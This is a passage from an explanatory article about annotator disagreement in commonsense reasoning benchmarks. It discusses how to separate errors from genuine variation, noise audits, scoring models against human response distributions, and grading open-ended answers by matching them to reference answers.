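But the categories also depend on judgment. The flower's neighbor is presumably the plant next to it, so the option "cast shadow" is a sensible answer. In the captain question, the option "man crew" is clumsy but close to what a ship without a captain needs. The categories also describe only the items, so they can't capture differences in norms between the people who rated them.

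In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a small language model flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA for unclear questions or options, compared with 2.8% of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The flagged items are only candidates for human review, and such candidates often turn out to be sound. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a different automatic method to look for wrong labels in ten well-known image, text and audio test sets, and human reviewers confirmed only 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

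### What evidence separates the causes?

To tell the causes apart, researchers can ask the same person again, ask how confident people are, collect written reasons, or add annotators. Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern:

| Cause | Same person asked again | Stated confidence | Written reason | Many more annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually changes the answer | high or low | doesn't fit the item or the answer | the minority stays small |
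| Badly written item | may change the answer | often low | shows different readings of the question | the split can persist |
| Open situation | may change the answer | often low | fills in a missing fact | the split persists |
| Different experience or norms | keeps the answer | often high | applies a different standard | the split persists and may follow groups |

#### Repeated answers and written reasons

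Weber-Genzel and colleagues combined two of these methods. Their four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels on 500 items. Each annotator later judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it. The annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reasons for it, and 37.6% of the items had at least one such error.

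Some disagreement remained after the errors were removed. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so many items still had two labels that at least one annotator considered valid. Both figures are probably higher than on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers drew their items from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Annotators can also change their minds without having made a mistake. In the second round, they could read everyone's explanations, and a good argument may have persuaded some of them. One item states that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether this fits with a price of "as much as $5". One annotator marked a contradiction because the text gives cents, not dollars, but later rejected this reasoning. The label therefore counts as an error under the researchers'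 rule, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

Written reasons could also help explain disagreement about Robin and Aubrey. Someone who chooses "a kind caretaker" and writes that Aubrey is a small child has assumed a fact that the question leaves out. If someone else also assumes Aubrey is a small child but chooses "a reliable friend", that assumption can't explain why their answers differ.

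#### Confidence at both ends of the scale

Ying and colleagues found some items on which people confidently gave opposite answers. One was the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." People's answers clustered near both ends of a slider from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic". The average would fall near the middle and make people look unsure, though many were quite sure.

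High confidence makes guessing unlikely, but it doesn't show that people understood the remark differently. Some people call any sarcastic remark ironic, while others use the word only when a speaker means the opposite of what they say. These two groups could understand the remark the same way and still disagree about whether it is "ironic". Ying and colleagues make a similar distinction between situations that leave the answer open and questions that people interpret differently. They argue that benchmark designers should be clear about which of these they want to measure.

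#### Disagreement that survives more annotators

With five annotators, slips can look like real disagreement. If each person has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one of two answers, at least two of the five will do so on about 8% of items. With 100 annotators, about 10 would choose the wrong answer, and a 60–40 split would be practically impossible from slips alone.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran this kind of test in 2019. They had 50 online workers label each of nearly 500 inference items and found disagreement that they could not dismiss as noise, according to Weber-Genzel and colleagues. A later collection, ChaosNLI, has 100 annotations for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and people still disagreed on most of them.

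These results rule out occasional slips as the main cause, but a confusing question can also divide 100 people. Although more annotators can show that a split is stable, the researcher still has to read the question or people's reasons to find its cause.

#### Groups of like-minded annotators

If people bring different norms to an item, the same people should tend to agree with each other on other items too. Chew and colleagues looked for this in the data from *VariErr NLI*. They divided the variation into item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, momentary lapses, and each annotator's interpretation of the item. They then estimated how much several factors affected whether one annotator (the judge) accepted an explanation by another (the writer). The judge's general strictness mattered about as much as the item (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on the model's scale). The pairing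 of writer and judge mattered less (0.48), but some pairs accepted each other's reasons more often than their general habits would predict.

Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation, but warn that it is not proof. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, and a group that disagrees with another may know more. The study also had only four annotators, which makes 16 pairings of writer and judge, and in four of these pairings the annotators judged their own work. People probably accept their own reasons more readily than other people's, which could explain some of the effect.

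No one seems to have collected all four kinds of evidence for CommonsenseQA or Social IQa, although Ying and colleagues recorded confidence for a small sample of Social IQa items.

### A noise audit of commonsense questions

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured disagreement without first sorting it by cause. They took their method from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which defines noise as variability in judgments that should be identical. One of its main examples is judges who give different sentences for the same crime.

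The audit starts with a table that has a row for each annotator and a column for each item. In this small example, 1 means the annotator found a sentence plausible and 0 means implausible. The first three sentences come from the audit, but the fourth and all the answers are invented.

| | He drinks milk | He drinks apple | A dog plays volleyball | She eats soup for breakfast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
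| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

*Level noise* reflects how much annotators differ in general leniency. Ana finds three sentences plausible and Dev only one. *Pattern noise*, as the audit first defines it, reflects differences between items. *System noise* is the total variation in the table. With SD for standard deviation, the formulas are:

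level noise = SD of the annotators' averages = 0.18

pattern noise = SD of the items' averages = 0.35

system noise = SD of all the labels = 0.50

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + residual

The residual here is 0.25 − 0.031 − 0.125, or about 0.094. It includes disagreements that general leniency can't explain. For example, Ben and Cleo have the same average but disagree about both the dog and the soup.

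This version of pattern noise is flawed because it can be large even when everyone agrees. If all annotators find the same 60 of 100 sentences plausible and the other 40 implausible, pattern noise is 0.49. Kejriwal and colleagues therefore added a modified version, the standard deviation of the items' standard deviations. In the earlier example, the items' standard deviations are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so modified pattern noise is 0.25. Replacing the original pattern noise with this value in the last formula gives a modified system noise of 0.43.

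The modified version measures how unevenly disagreement is spread across items. It is zero when everyone agrees, but also when annotators split evenly on every item. A benchmark with more disagreement can therefore have a lower value, as Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge for the extreme case.

#### What the audit found

Kejriwal and colleagues audited two collections. One was TG-CSR, a set of questions about a trip abroad, camping, bad weather and a dental cleaning. Six annotators, three doctoral students and three researchers involved in the study, answered 2,379 prompts in two formats. In one, they rated possible answers from 1 to 4, and the team later reduced these ratings to two categories. In the other, they marked statements true or false.

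Modified pattern noise was between 0.22 and 0.23 in all eight combinations of topic and format, while level noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. Combining the level noise with the residual implies that two randomly chosen annotators would have disagreed on roughly 15% to 19% of the prompts.

Changing the format affected level noise more than pattern noise. On the bad-weather questions, level noise fell from 0.16 to 0.05 when annotators answered true or false instead of using a rating scale, and it also fell on two of the other three topics. The annotators and the underlying questions were the same, so some of the apparent difference between people probably came from how they used the scale.

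The second collection, ComVE, has short sentences that are either plausible or implausible. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 244 workers rated 2,000 of these sentences, with five ratings per sentence. All five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences, one disagreed with the other four on 497, and the workers split three to two on 254.

These counts allow a rough check on whether slips alone could explain the disagreement. Suppose that every rating had the same chance of being a slip and that people otherwise agreed. A slip rate of 9.7% would produce the observed disagreement between pairs of workers, but only about 154 sentences would split three to two. In the audit, 254 did, so some sentences must have divided people more than others. Excluding workers who had rated few sentences brought level noise below 0.05 but hardly changed pattern noise, which also suggests that careless workers were not the main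 source of disagreement.

#### The effect on measured performance

To test how noise affects scores, Kejriwal and colleagues scored one annotator at a time as if they were a model, using the other annotators' most common answers as the key. They report that noise changed estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases. On TG-CSR, most annotators scored above 85%, with margins of error of about three to five points. But a test with 300 prompts has a margin of about that size even if its answer key is perfect, so not all of this uncertainty comes from the annotators.

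They put the effect on ChatGPT at more than 4%. They tested it on 100 ComVE sentences from each level of agreement, and scored it against both the workers' majority and the key published with the benchmark:

| Workers' ratings | Sentences in the collection | Accuracy against the workers' majority | Accuracy against the published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| One disagreed | 497 | 90% | 86% |
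| Split three to two | 254 | 70% | 76% |

The choice of answer key changed ChatGPT's accuracy by four to six points on the sentences that divided people. But the changes went in opposite directions, and most sentences had unanimous ratings, so accuracy on the whole collection, weighted by group size, is about 90.6% with one key and 90.4% with the other. Removing all the sentences that divided people would raise it to 95%.

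The audit did not cover CommonsenseQA or Social IQa, and its figures may not apply to them. A ComVE worker judged one sentence at a time, while someone answering a Social IQa item chooses among three options that may all be true.

### Is "noise" the right word?

In defining noise, Kahneman and his co-authors assume that the judgments should be identical. This is reasonable for judges, because two people who commit the same crime deserve the same treatment, but it is less obvious that everyone should give the same answer about a dog playing volleyball. Someone who has seen a dog knock a ball over a net may call the sentence plausible, while someone who thinks of teams and rules may not. Kejriwal and colleagues write that such individual differences should not be eliminated from a benchmark, so for them "noise" does not always mean error.

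*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarizes Aroyo and Welty's 2015 argument that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in an item rather than an annotator's mistake. In 2022 Plank named such disagreement *human label variation*, a term that covers cases where the situation leaves the answer open and cases where people apply different norms. Plank also described how this variation affects data collection, training and evaluation. Researchers known as perspectivists go further and want to preserve annotators' different opinions throughout these stages instead of reducing them to one label.

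This view still allows for some answers being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates variation from errors, which include careless answers, misunderstood instructions and technical faults. It cites an analysis of two collections in which people compared chatbot replies. More than 30% of the examples had some disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors. Choosing between two replies depends more on taste than answering a question about what a river contains, so errors could well make up a larger share of the disagreement on CommonsenseQA.

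Researchers who treat every unusual answer as a valid perspective will also keep labels that are mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets they studied were wrong. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class observed variation in advance as either information or noise.

Separating annotation errors from real differences by hand is slow. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' 2024 study, each annotator spent about 41 hours on 500 items over two rounds. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding errors in that study but did worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can write explanations for the labels and use them to detect errors.

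### Should benchmark designers remove disputed items?

Palta and colleagues want each item to have only one valid interpretation, with all the options written for that interpretation. They also suggest adding an option such as "question does not make sense". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) supports removing items with no stable best answer. Such items may still be useful for training, where errors average out over many examples, but they make poor test items because models are ranked as if every label were correct.

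Ying and colleagues want designers to keep ambiguous items and even look for more. They argue that people deal with incomplete information all the time, and that a test of only clear cases can't show how a model handles it.

The two groups disagree less about badly written items. Neither position gives a reason to keep the question about Skylar's stove, since a wide spread of answers would mostly reflect confusion about the question. They give different advice on items like the one about Robin and Aubrey, where people can understand every word and still reach different answers.

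#### Human-level and human-like

The better choice depends on what the test is for. Ying and colleagues call a system *human-level* if it performs a task at least as accurately as people do. They call it *human-like* if its answers also resemble people's in other ways, including their mistakes, uncertainty and range. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like.

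A test of human-level skill needs items on which a better reasoner is more likely to choose the gold label. If half of all careful readers call Robin a caretaker and half call Robin a friend, neither answer shows skill, and the item mainly adds noise to the score. The designer could remove the item, state in the story that Aubrey is two years old, or add the option "the story doesn't say" and make it the gold label, so that the item tests whether a model notices the missing fact.

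For a test of human-like judgment, the same item is valuable unchanged. A model that always answers "caretaker" with complete certainty differs from an evenly divided population, and a test without such items would not reveal the difference. But keeping the item is useful only if the designer also keeps people's answers, because with a single gold label, half of those answers would still count as wrong.

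The distinction is harder to apply to social questions than to mathematics. People can all be wrong about a sum, but if most people in Ash's position would feel proud after retaking the test, it is hard to see how "proud" could be the wrong answer. Skill at social reasoning includes knowing how people are likely to react and when their reactions will differ. A designer who removes every item that divides people can no longer test that knowledge, even if the aim was only to measure skill.

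#### What is left after removal

Removing disputed items can also change what a test measures. About 21% of Social IQa's questions are about feelings. Suppose, for illustration, that people dispute 40% of those questions and 15% of the others. Removing every disputed item would shrink the test by a fifth and cut the share about feelings to 16%. The new score would probably be higher and more reliable, but it would depend more on questions like whether someone mops up a spill. No published count shows which types of Social IQa question lose the most items, so the actual shift could be larger or smaller.

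On ComVE, removing only the sentences with a three-to-two split would shrink the collection by 12.7%, while removing every sentence with a dissenting vote would shrink it by 37.6%. With five annotators, even the milder rule would misclassify many sentences. If the whole population is evenly split on a sentence, five annotators will still vote unanimously or four to one 37.5% of the time, and the sentence will stay in the test.

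Removing items that annotators disagree on also misses disagreement with people who weren't surveyed. Palta and colleagues recruited only people in the United States who spoke English as their primary language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They acknowledge that this limits their results to a US-centered view. These annotators might all agree on how a guest should behave at dinner, and an item about this would count as having a single interpretation, even though people in another country might all give a different answer.

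## What does accuracy leave out when people disagree?

A designer who keeps the items people disagree on can also record the share of people who choose each option, which is called the item's *response distribution* or *soft label*.

Social IQa's annotators wrote two correct answers to the question of what Alex will want to do next. Imagine an item that offers both of them along with one odd option, and suppose that 60% of people choose "mop up", 30% "order take out" and 10% "taste the food". Three invented models divide their probability among the options like this:

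| | Mop up | Order take out | Taste the food | Accuracy | Total variation | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | | | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | correct | 0.4 | 0.80 | infinite |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% | correct | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Model C | 40% | 50% | 10% | wrong | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Accuracy depends only on a model's top choice, so A and B are correct and C is wrong. C would score the same if its top choice were tasting the food off the floor instead of getting take out, even though three times as many people choose take out.

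C does better than A on the other three measures, where lower is better. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and people's shares. For C it is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, so 20 people in 100 would have to change their answers to produce C's distribution, compared with 40 for A's.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, compares a model with one person at a time. It treats the person's answer as 1 and the other options as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the model's probabilities. Model A scores 0 against the 60% of people who choose "mop up" and 2 against the other 40%, so its average is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. Model A's average log score is infinite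 because it gave zero probability to the answers that the other 40% choose.

### Why the majority answer maximizes agreement

Suppose that a model's score is how often it agrees with a randomly chosen person. If the model picks the three options with probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃, then:

agreement = 0.6r₁ + 0.3r₂ + 0.1r₃ ≤ 0.6(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) = 0.6

The two sides are equal only if the model always answers "mop up". The same argument works for any item, with the largest share in place of 0.6. A model that varied its answers at the same rates as people would agree with a random person 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46% of the time, which is 14 points lower than if it always answered "mop up".

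The Brier and log scores have a different optimum. Let p stand for people's share of each option and q for the model's probability. Against a person who chooses a particular option, the Brier score is the sum of q² over all options, minus twice the q of the chosen option, plus 1. Averaging over people and rearranging gives:

expected Brier score = sum of (q − p)² + (1 − sum of p²)

The last part, 0.54 here, doesn't depend on the model. The rest is zero only when q equals p for every option, so a model gets its best expected score by outputting the true distribution.

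For the log score, the extra cost of reporting q instead of p is the sum of p × ln(p/q). Because ln(x) is never greater than x − 1:

sum of p × ln(q/p) ≤ sum of p × (q/p − 1) = sum of q − sum of p = 0

Reversing the sign shows that the extra loss is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. For C, it is about 0.09.

### The ceiling on agreement with individuals

On this item, neither a model nor a person can match the answers of more than 60% of people without information about who is answering. Over a whole test, the ceiling is the average share of people who choose each item's most popular answer.

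Raw agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of that ceiling. The chance that two random people agree on an item is the sum of p², and the ceiling, which is the largest share, lies between this sum and its square root. In the example, these limits are 46% and 68%, and the true ceiling is 60%. The votes in Palta and colleagues' study imply raw agreement of roughly 77% on both Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, which puts the ceiling between roughly 77% and 88%.

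A model can reach 100% accuracy by matching every gold label, including labels that a large minority of people would reject.

### One hundred answers per item

ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 annotations per item, is the main early experiment on response distributions. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*) built it from 4,645 existing test items and paid workers at most about $23,000 in total. To keep careless workers out, they mixed in easy items on which over 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of these wrong.

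About a third of the items, 1,532, come from the commonsense task αNLI. In each one, people read the beginning and end of a story and choose which of two sentences better explains what happened in between. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) reports that workers wrote a plausible middle sentence and later an implausible one, so the original label mostly records which sentence the writers intended to be plausible.

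The other items are inference items from SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues chose ones on which only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. Two of these items show how little a 3–2 vote reveals. The original annotators had voted 3–2 that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, and by the same margin that a person gliding under a huge parachute is falling to safety. Among 100 new annotators, 93 said that the headphones don't settle whether she is listening to music, while the parachute item split people 50–50. Scoring against a single gold label would count both items the same as one with a 5–0 vote.

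The new majority differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. The αNLI figure is the most relevant to commonsense tests, because Nie and colleagues used that task's whole development set, whereas for SNLI and MNLI they selected items on which the original annotators had disagreed.

#### Accuracy and distance from people

Nie and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the shares of people choosing each answer, using the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. This measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, and it is 0 when they are identical. In the worked example, using natural logarithms, the distance from people's answers is about 0.40 for model A and about 0.15 for model C.

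| | αNLI accuracy | αNLI distance | MNLI accuracy | MNLI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | – | 0.32 | – | 0.30 |
| BERT-base | 65% | 0.32 | 56% | 0.31 |
| ALBERT | 85% | 0.22 | 59% | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 0.21 | 64% | 0.31 |
| Another 100 people | 97% | 0.04 | 86% | 0.07 |

Accuracy here is measured against the new majority answer, and the last row is based on 200 items per collection. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large was the most accurate model, but its probabilities were slightly further from people's answers than an equal split. On αNLI, the more accurate models were also closer to people. This is probably because people either nearly all agree or are strongly divided on most αNLI items, and where they nearly all agree, a confident correct answer is close to the distribution of their answers.

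These 2020 models were trained on single labels, so they hadn't been taught to predict how annotators' answers would split. The result shows that accuracy is a poor guide to this ability, though the models might have been able to learn it.

Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, partly because the majority answer on a divided item is uncertain. In one αNLI story, Uncle Jock becomes rich and is poor again a year later. Of 100 people, 52 chose the explanation that he managed his money badly, and 48 chose the one that he spent it on extravagant things. The standard error is five points, so another group of 100 could easily reverse the majority. It is much more certain that people are about evenly divided than that either explanation is the majority choice.

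#### Gains near the top of the scale

When a new group of 100 people voted on αNLI items, the majority answer matched the original label 88.5% of the time. The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 85.3% against the same labels. A model that scored well above 88.5% would match those labels more often than a new group of people does. Its accuracy wouldn't show whether it reasoned better than the group or had learned the habits of the people who wrote the items.

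Palta and colleagues' 2024 results show the same problem on Social IQa. Yi 34B and the human majority both matched the answer key on 94.4% of the undisputed items. The model scored about two points lower overall, entirely because of the disputed items, where it matched the key 61.5% of the time and the human majority 71.2%. A smaller model, Yi 9B, scored 73.1% on the disputed items, slightly above the human majority, but there were so few of these items that a single answer changes a score by almost four points.

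### Does better reasoning help models predict a split?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how annotators had judged hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some were ordinary chat models, and the others were versions of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length by practicing on problems with checkable answers.

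On cases where at least a third of annotators took the minority side, the R1 models came closer to the human split in only 18% of the comparisons. Ordinary chat models did better with step-by-step reasoning than without it in 70%. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on single correct answers held the R1 models back, since reasoning itself was not the obstacle. In a sample of replies they read, the R1 models tended to reason as if every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way.

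Even the better results were worse than always predicting an even split. With two possible labels and a minority of at least a third, that prediction would have a total variation of at most 0.17. Without solved examples in the prompt, the R1 models averaged between 0.22 and 0.26 on the five datasets, and the chat models with step-by-step reasoning averaged between 0.19 and 0.24.

Models came closer to the split among annotators when they stated a percentage than when researchers sampled ten answers and counted them. Sampling was better at finding the majority label, which is further evidence that predicting the majority and predicting the split are separate skills.

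In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI. They gave each model another model's reasoning and recorded how its answers changed. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the model reading it accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from people's answers. The reasoning usually ended with a firm conclusion, such as "A must be correct", which determined the top answer but gave little guidance on how to divide the remaining probability.

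Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning brought nearly all the models closer to people's answers. On αNLI, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.0%, and the distance between its answer shares and people's fell from 0.108 to 0.084. But they calculated the models' shares by dividing each option's raw score by the total, which makes the shares much more even than the model's own probabilities. Raw scores of 20 and 15 become 57% and 43% this way, whereas the usual softmax gives 99.3% and 0.7%. The distances therefore can't be compared with those from 2020, and they don't show that newer models' actual probabilities are closer to people's answers.

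### Does training on people's answers help?

About a fifth of Social IQa's questions ask how someone will feel, so emotion labels are a useful comparison. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people using 28 categories. They collected 40 replies per comment from each model and compared the distribution of those replies with that of the human labels, using Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1.

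GPT-5.4-mini was at a distance of 0.56 from people, Claude Haiku 4.5 was at 0.59, and the two open models were at 0.45 and 0.58. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller and older model trained on the same collection, was closer, at 0.30. It also better predicted which comments would divide people, with a correlation of 0.47 between its uncertainty and people's, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the others.

Much of the gap was not due to disagreement. On comments where all annotators chose the same emotion, the four general models were 0.31 to 0.56 from people, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. They were better at emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, than at approval or realization, which depend more on context. The general models were small and inexpensive, so a company's strongest model may do better.

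Ni and colleagues found a similar but less consistent advantage for training. On divided judgments of chatbot replies, a small model trained on thousands of human judgments had a distance of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the best large model. On divided hate speech items, the best large model did better, with a distance of 0.17 compared with 0.25 for the small trained model.

#### Predicting individual people

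LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a series of public competitions on this problem. The 2025 edition asked teams to predict either the response distribution or the label that each annotator would choose (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's label first and then added up the labels. The second-place system did this by showing a language model ten earlier labels from each annotator (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*).

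A system that is told which annotator is answering can in principle beat the agreement ceiling, because it can predict different answers for different people. This proved hard in a competition that used possibly ironic replies in nine languages. Always predicting the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions about new annotators.

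### Scores for distributions have flaws too

The LeWiDi organizers stopped using *cross-entropy*, an average log score, because it behaved counterintuitively. In the worked example, Model B scores 0.90 even though it reproduces people's answers exactly, whereas a perfect model would score 0 on a unanimous item. For the irony data, the organizers instead used the *Manhattan distance*, which is twice the total variation. The winner's distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for giving every item the same typical distribution.

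The Manhattan distance works well when researchers know the true distribution, but the irony data has only about five annotators per item. If 70% of people find a reply ironic, the most likely result from five annotators is a 4–1 vote. A model would get a slightly better expected score by reporting 80% than by reporting the true 70%. With one annotator per item, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the majority answer, as with accuracy.

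Squared distance avoids this problem. On the item about Alex, the average squared distance between the votes of five random people and the true distribution would be 0.54 / 5 ≈ 0.11. Model B would get that penalty on average even though it matches the true distribution exactly, and the penalty is larger than the 0.08 that separates C from the true distribution. But sampling adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so the average over many items still ranks the models correctly. With 100 annotators, the penalty is only about 0.005.

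#### An average can hide a split

In 2026, the yearly competition series SemEval included a task on plausibility ratings. Models read a short story containing a word with two meanings and rated how plausible one of the meanings was, from 1 to 5. A rating counted as accurate if it was within one standard deviation of the human average, or within one point if the standard deviation was less than one. A second measure compared the model's ranking of the items with people's ranking.

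Islam and Erana (2026) report in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* that the winning team's ratings were accurate 93% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Islam and Erana's own system, which averaged the ratings of several models, came fourth. It later reached 92% and 0.85 with ten models, while the best single model reached 86% and 0.78. Here too, prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered the results of six of the ten models on the development items.

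These high scores measure how close a model's answers are to the average rating. In an example from Islam and Erana, five people rate a meaning 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 3, so a model is counted as accurate if it answers 3, which nobody chose, and wrong if it answers 1, which two people chose. On 17% to 18% of the items, at least one person gave the lowest rating and another gave the highest. A model that always answered 3 would be accurate on every item with an average between 2 and 4, though the rank correlation would show that it doesn't distinguish between items.

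### Should a model reproduce every answer people give?

On subjective questions, Ying and colleagues want models scored against people's distributions, but those distributions can include mistakes. In the item about Alex, some of the 10% who chose "taste the food" may have clicked the wrong option. Suppose they all did, and a fourth model gives 65% to mopping up, 35% to take out and nothing to tasting the food. Its probabilities may fit the situation better than model B's, but B scores better on all three distribution measures. The fourth model's total variation is only 0.1, and its expected Brier score is 0.555, barely worse than B's 0.54. Its log score is infinite, as is model A's, even though A also gave nothing to take out.

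## Would answers in the model's own words solve the problem?

A response distribution gives credit for a minority answer, but only if that answer is on the list. Letting the model write its own answer removes this limit. The test's designers must still decide how many answers to accept, and there are existing tests for each combination of the two choices:

| | One accepted answer | Many accepted answers |
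|---|---|---|
| **Closed output** | Social IQa | OpinionQA |
| **Open output** | SimpleQA | ProtoQA |

OpinionQA has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. One asks what priority the federal government should give to increasing education spending. Of the people surveyed, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) scored a small model by how far its probabilities would have to move along this scale to match people's answers. Every survey answer therefore affected the score, even though the model only picked a letter.

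A test can let the model write its own answers and still leave no room for disagreement. In SimpleQA, the model answers short factual questions in its own words, but according to Chandak and colleagues, the test's creators asked for questions with "single, indisputable, short answers". Kelly set much the same condition for his reading test in 1915.

### Matching a written answer to a reference

Until recently, the main obstacle to open output was grading. Chandak and colleagues propose a method called *answer matching*, which can reuse the questions and gold labels of a multiple-choice test:

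1. The model receives the question without the options.
2. It writes an answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the written answer and the gold label, which now serves as the *reference answer*.
4. The matcher decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, and the score is the share that do.

The matcher doesn't have to know whether an answer is right, which makes its job easier than that of a judge model working without a reference. Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems from a collection called MATH, where software can determine which answers are correct:

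| Method | Agreement with correct grading (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option with the most probable text | 0.07 |

A tiny model with a reference answer graded far more accurately than a huge model without one. The fourth method also shows that a grader can produce a plausible average score while misgrading many answers. It put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its pi of 0.43 means that it gave the wrong verdict on roughly 28% of the problems. The averages were close because it accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones about equally often.

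Conventional software can't check most answers written in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues had people grade hundreds of answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The graders could search the web and spent over a minute on each answer. Recent language models that compared each answer with a reference answer agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even a model with four billion parameters came close. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were accepting wrong answers.

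However, the human graders also worked from the reference answer, because few could have known the material. Their agreement with the matchers shows that models can compare meanings about as well as people. It doesn't show whether the reference was the best answer, or the only good one.

Having models answer in their own words also changed their rankings. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while several of OpenAI's GPT models rose. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20%, and the best model scored 60%. Using a model to grade the answers didn't make the tests more expensive to run, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options, often solving the problem first and then going through the list.

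These results apply only to questions whose reference answer can be worked out from the question alone. Many exam questions rely on their options to show what kind of answer the examiner wants. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several correct answers. This eliminated more than half of the questions and left a larger proportion from science and mathematics. They say their findings don't cover questions with several correct answers. Test designers can make such questions more specific or supply a list of reference answers.

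### What would happen to Ash?

In the Social IQa item about Ash's successful retake of a test, the matcher would compare each written answer with the gold label, "accomplished":

| Written answer | Same meaning as "accomplished"? |
|---|---|
| "like they've achieved something" | yes |
| "proud" | doubtful |
| "relieved" | no |
| "happy" | no |
| "annoyed at having failed the first time" | no |

A strict matcher would reject the last four answers, and a lenient one might accept "proud". All four are reasonable feelings after passing a test on the second attempt. The few people who rated the options in 2024 found both "proud" and "relieved" more plausible than the gold label.

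Letting a model answer in its own words could even make the single gold label more of a problem here. A model that would have written "relieved" might still pick "accomplished" from a list of three, since it also fits the story. Without the list, the model has no indication of which suitable word the annotator had in mind.

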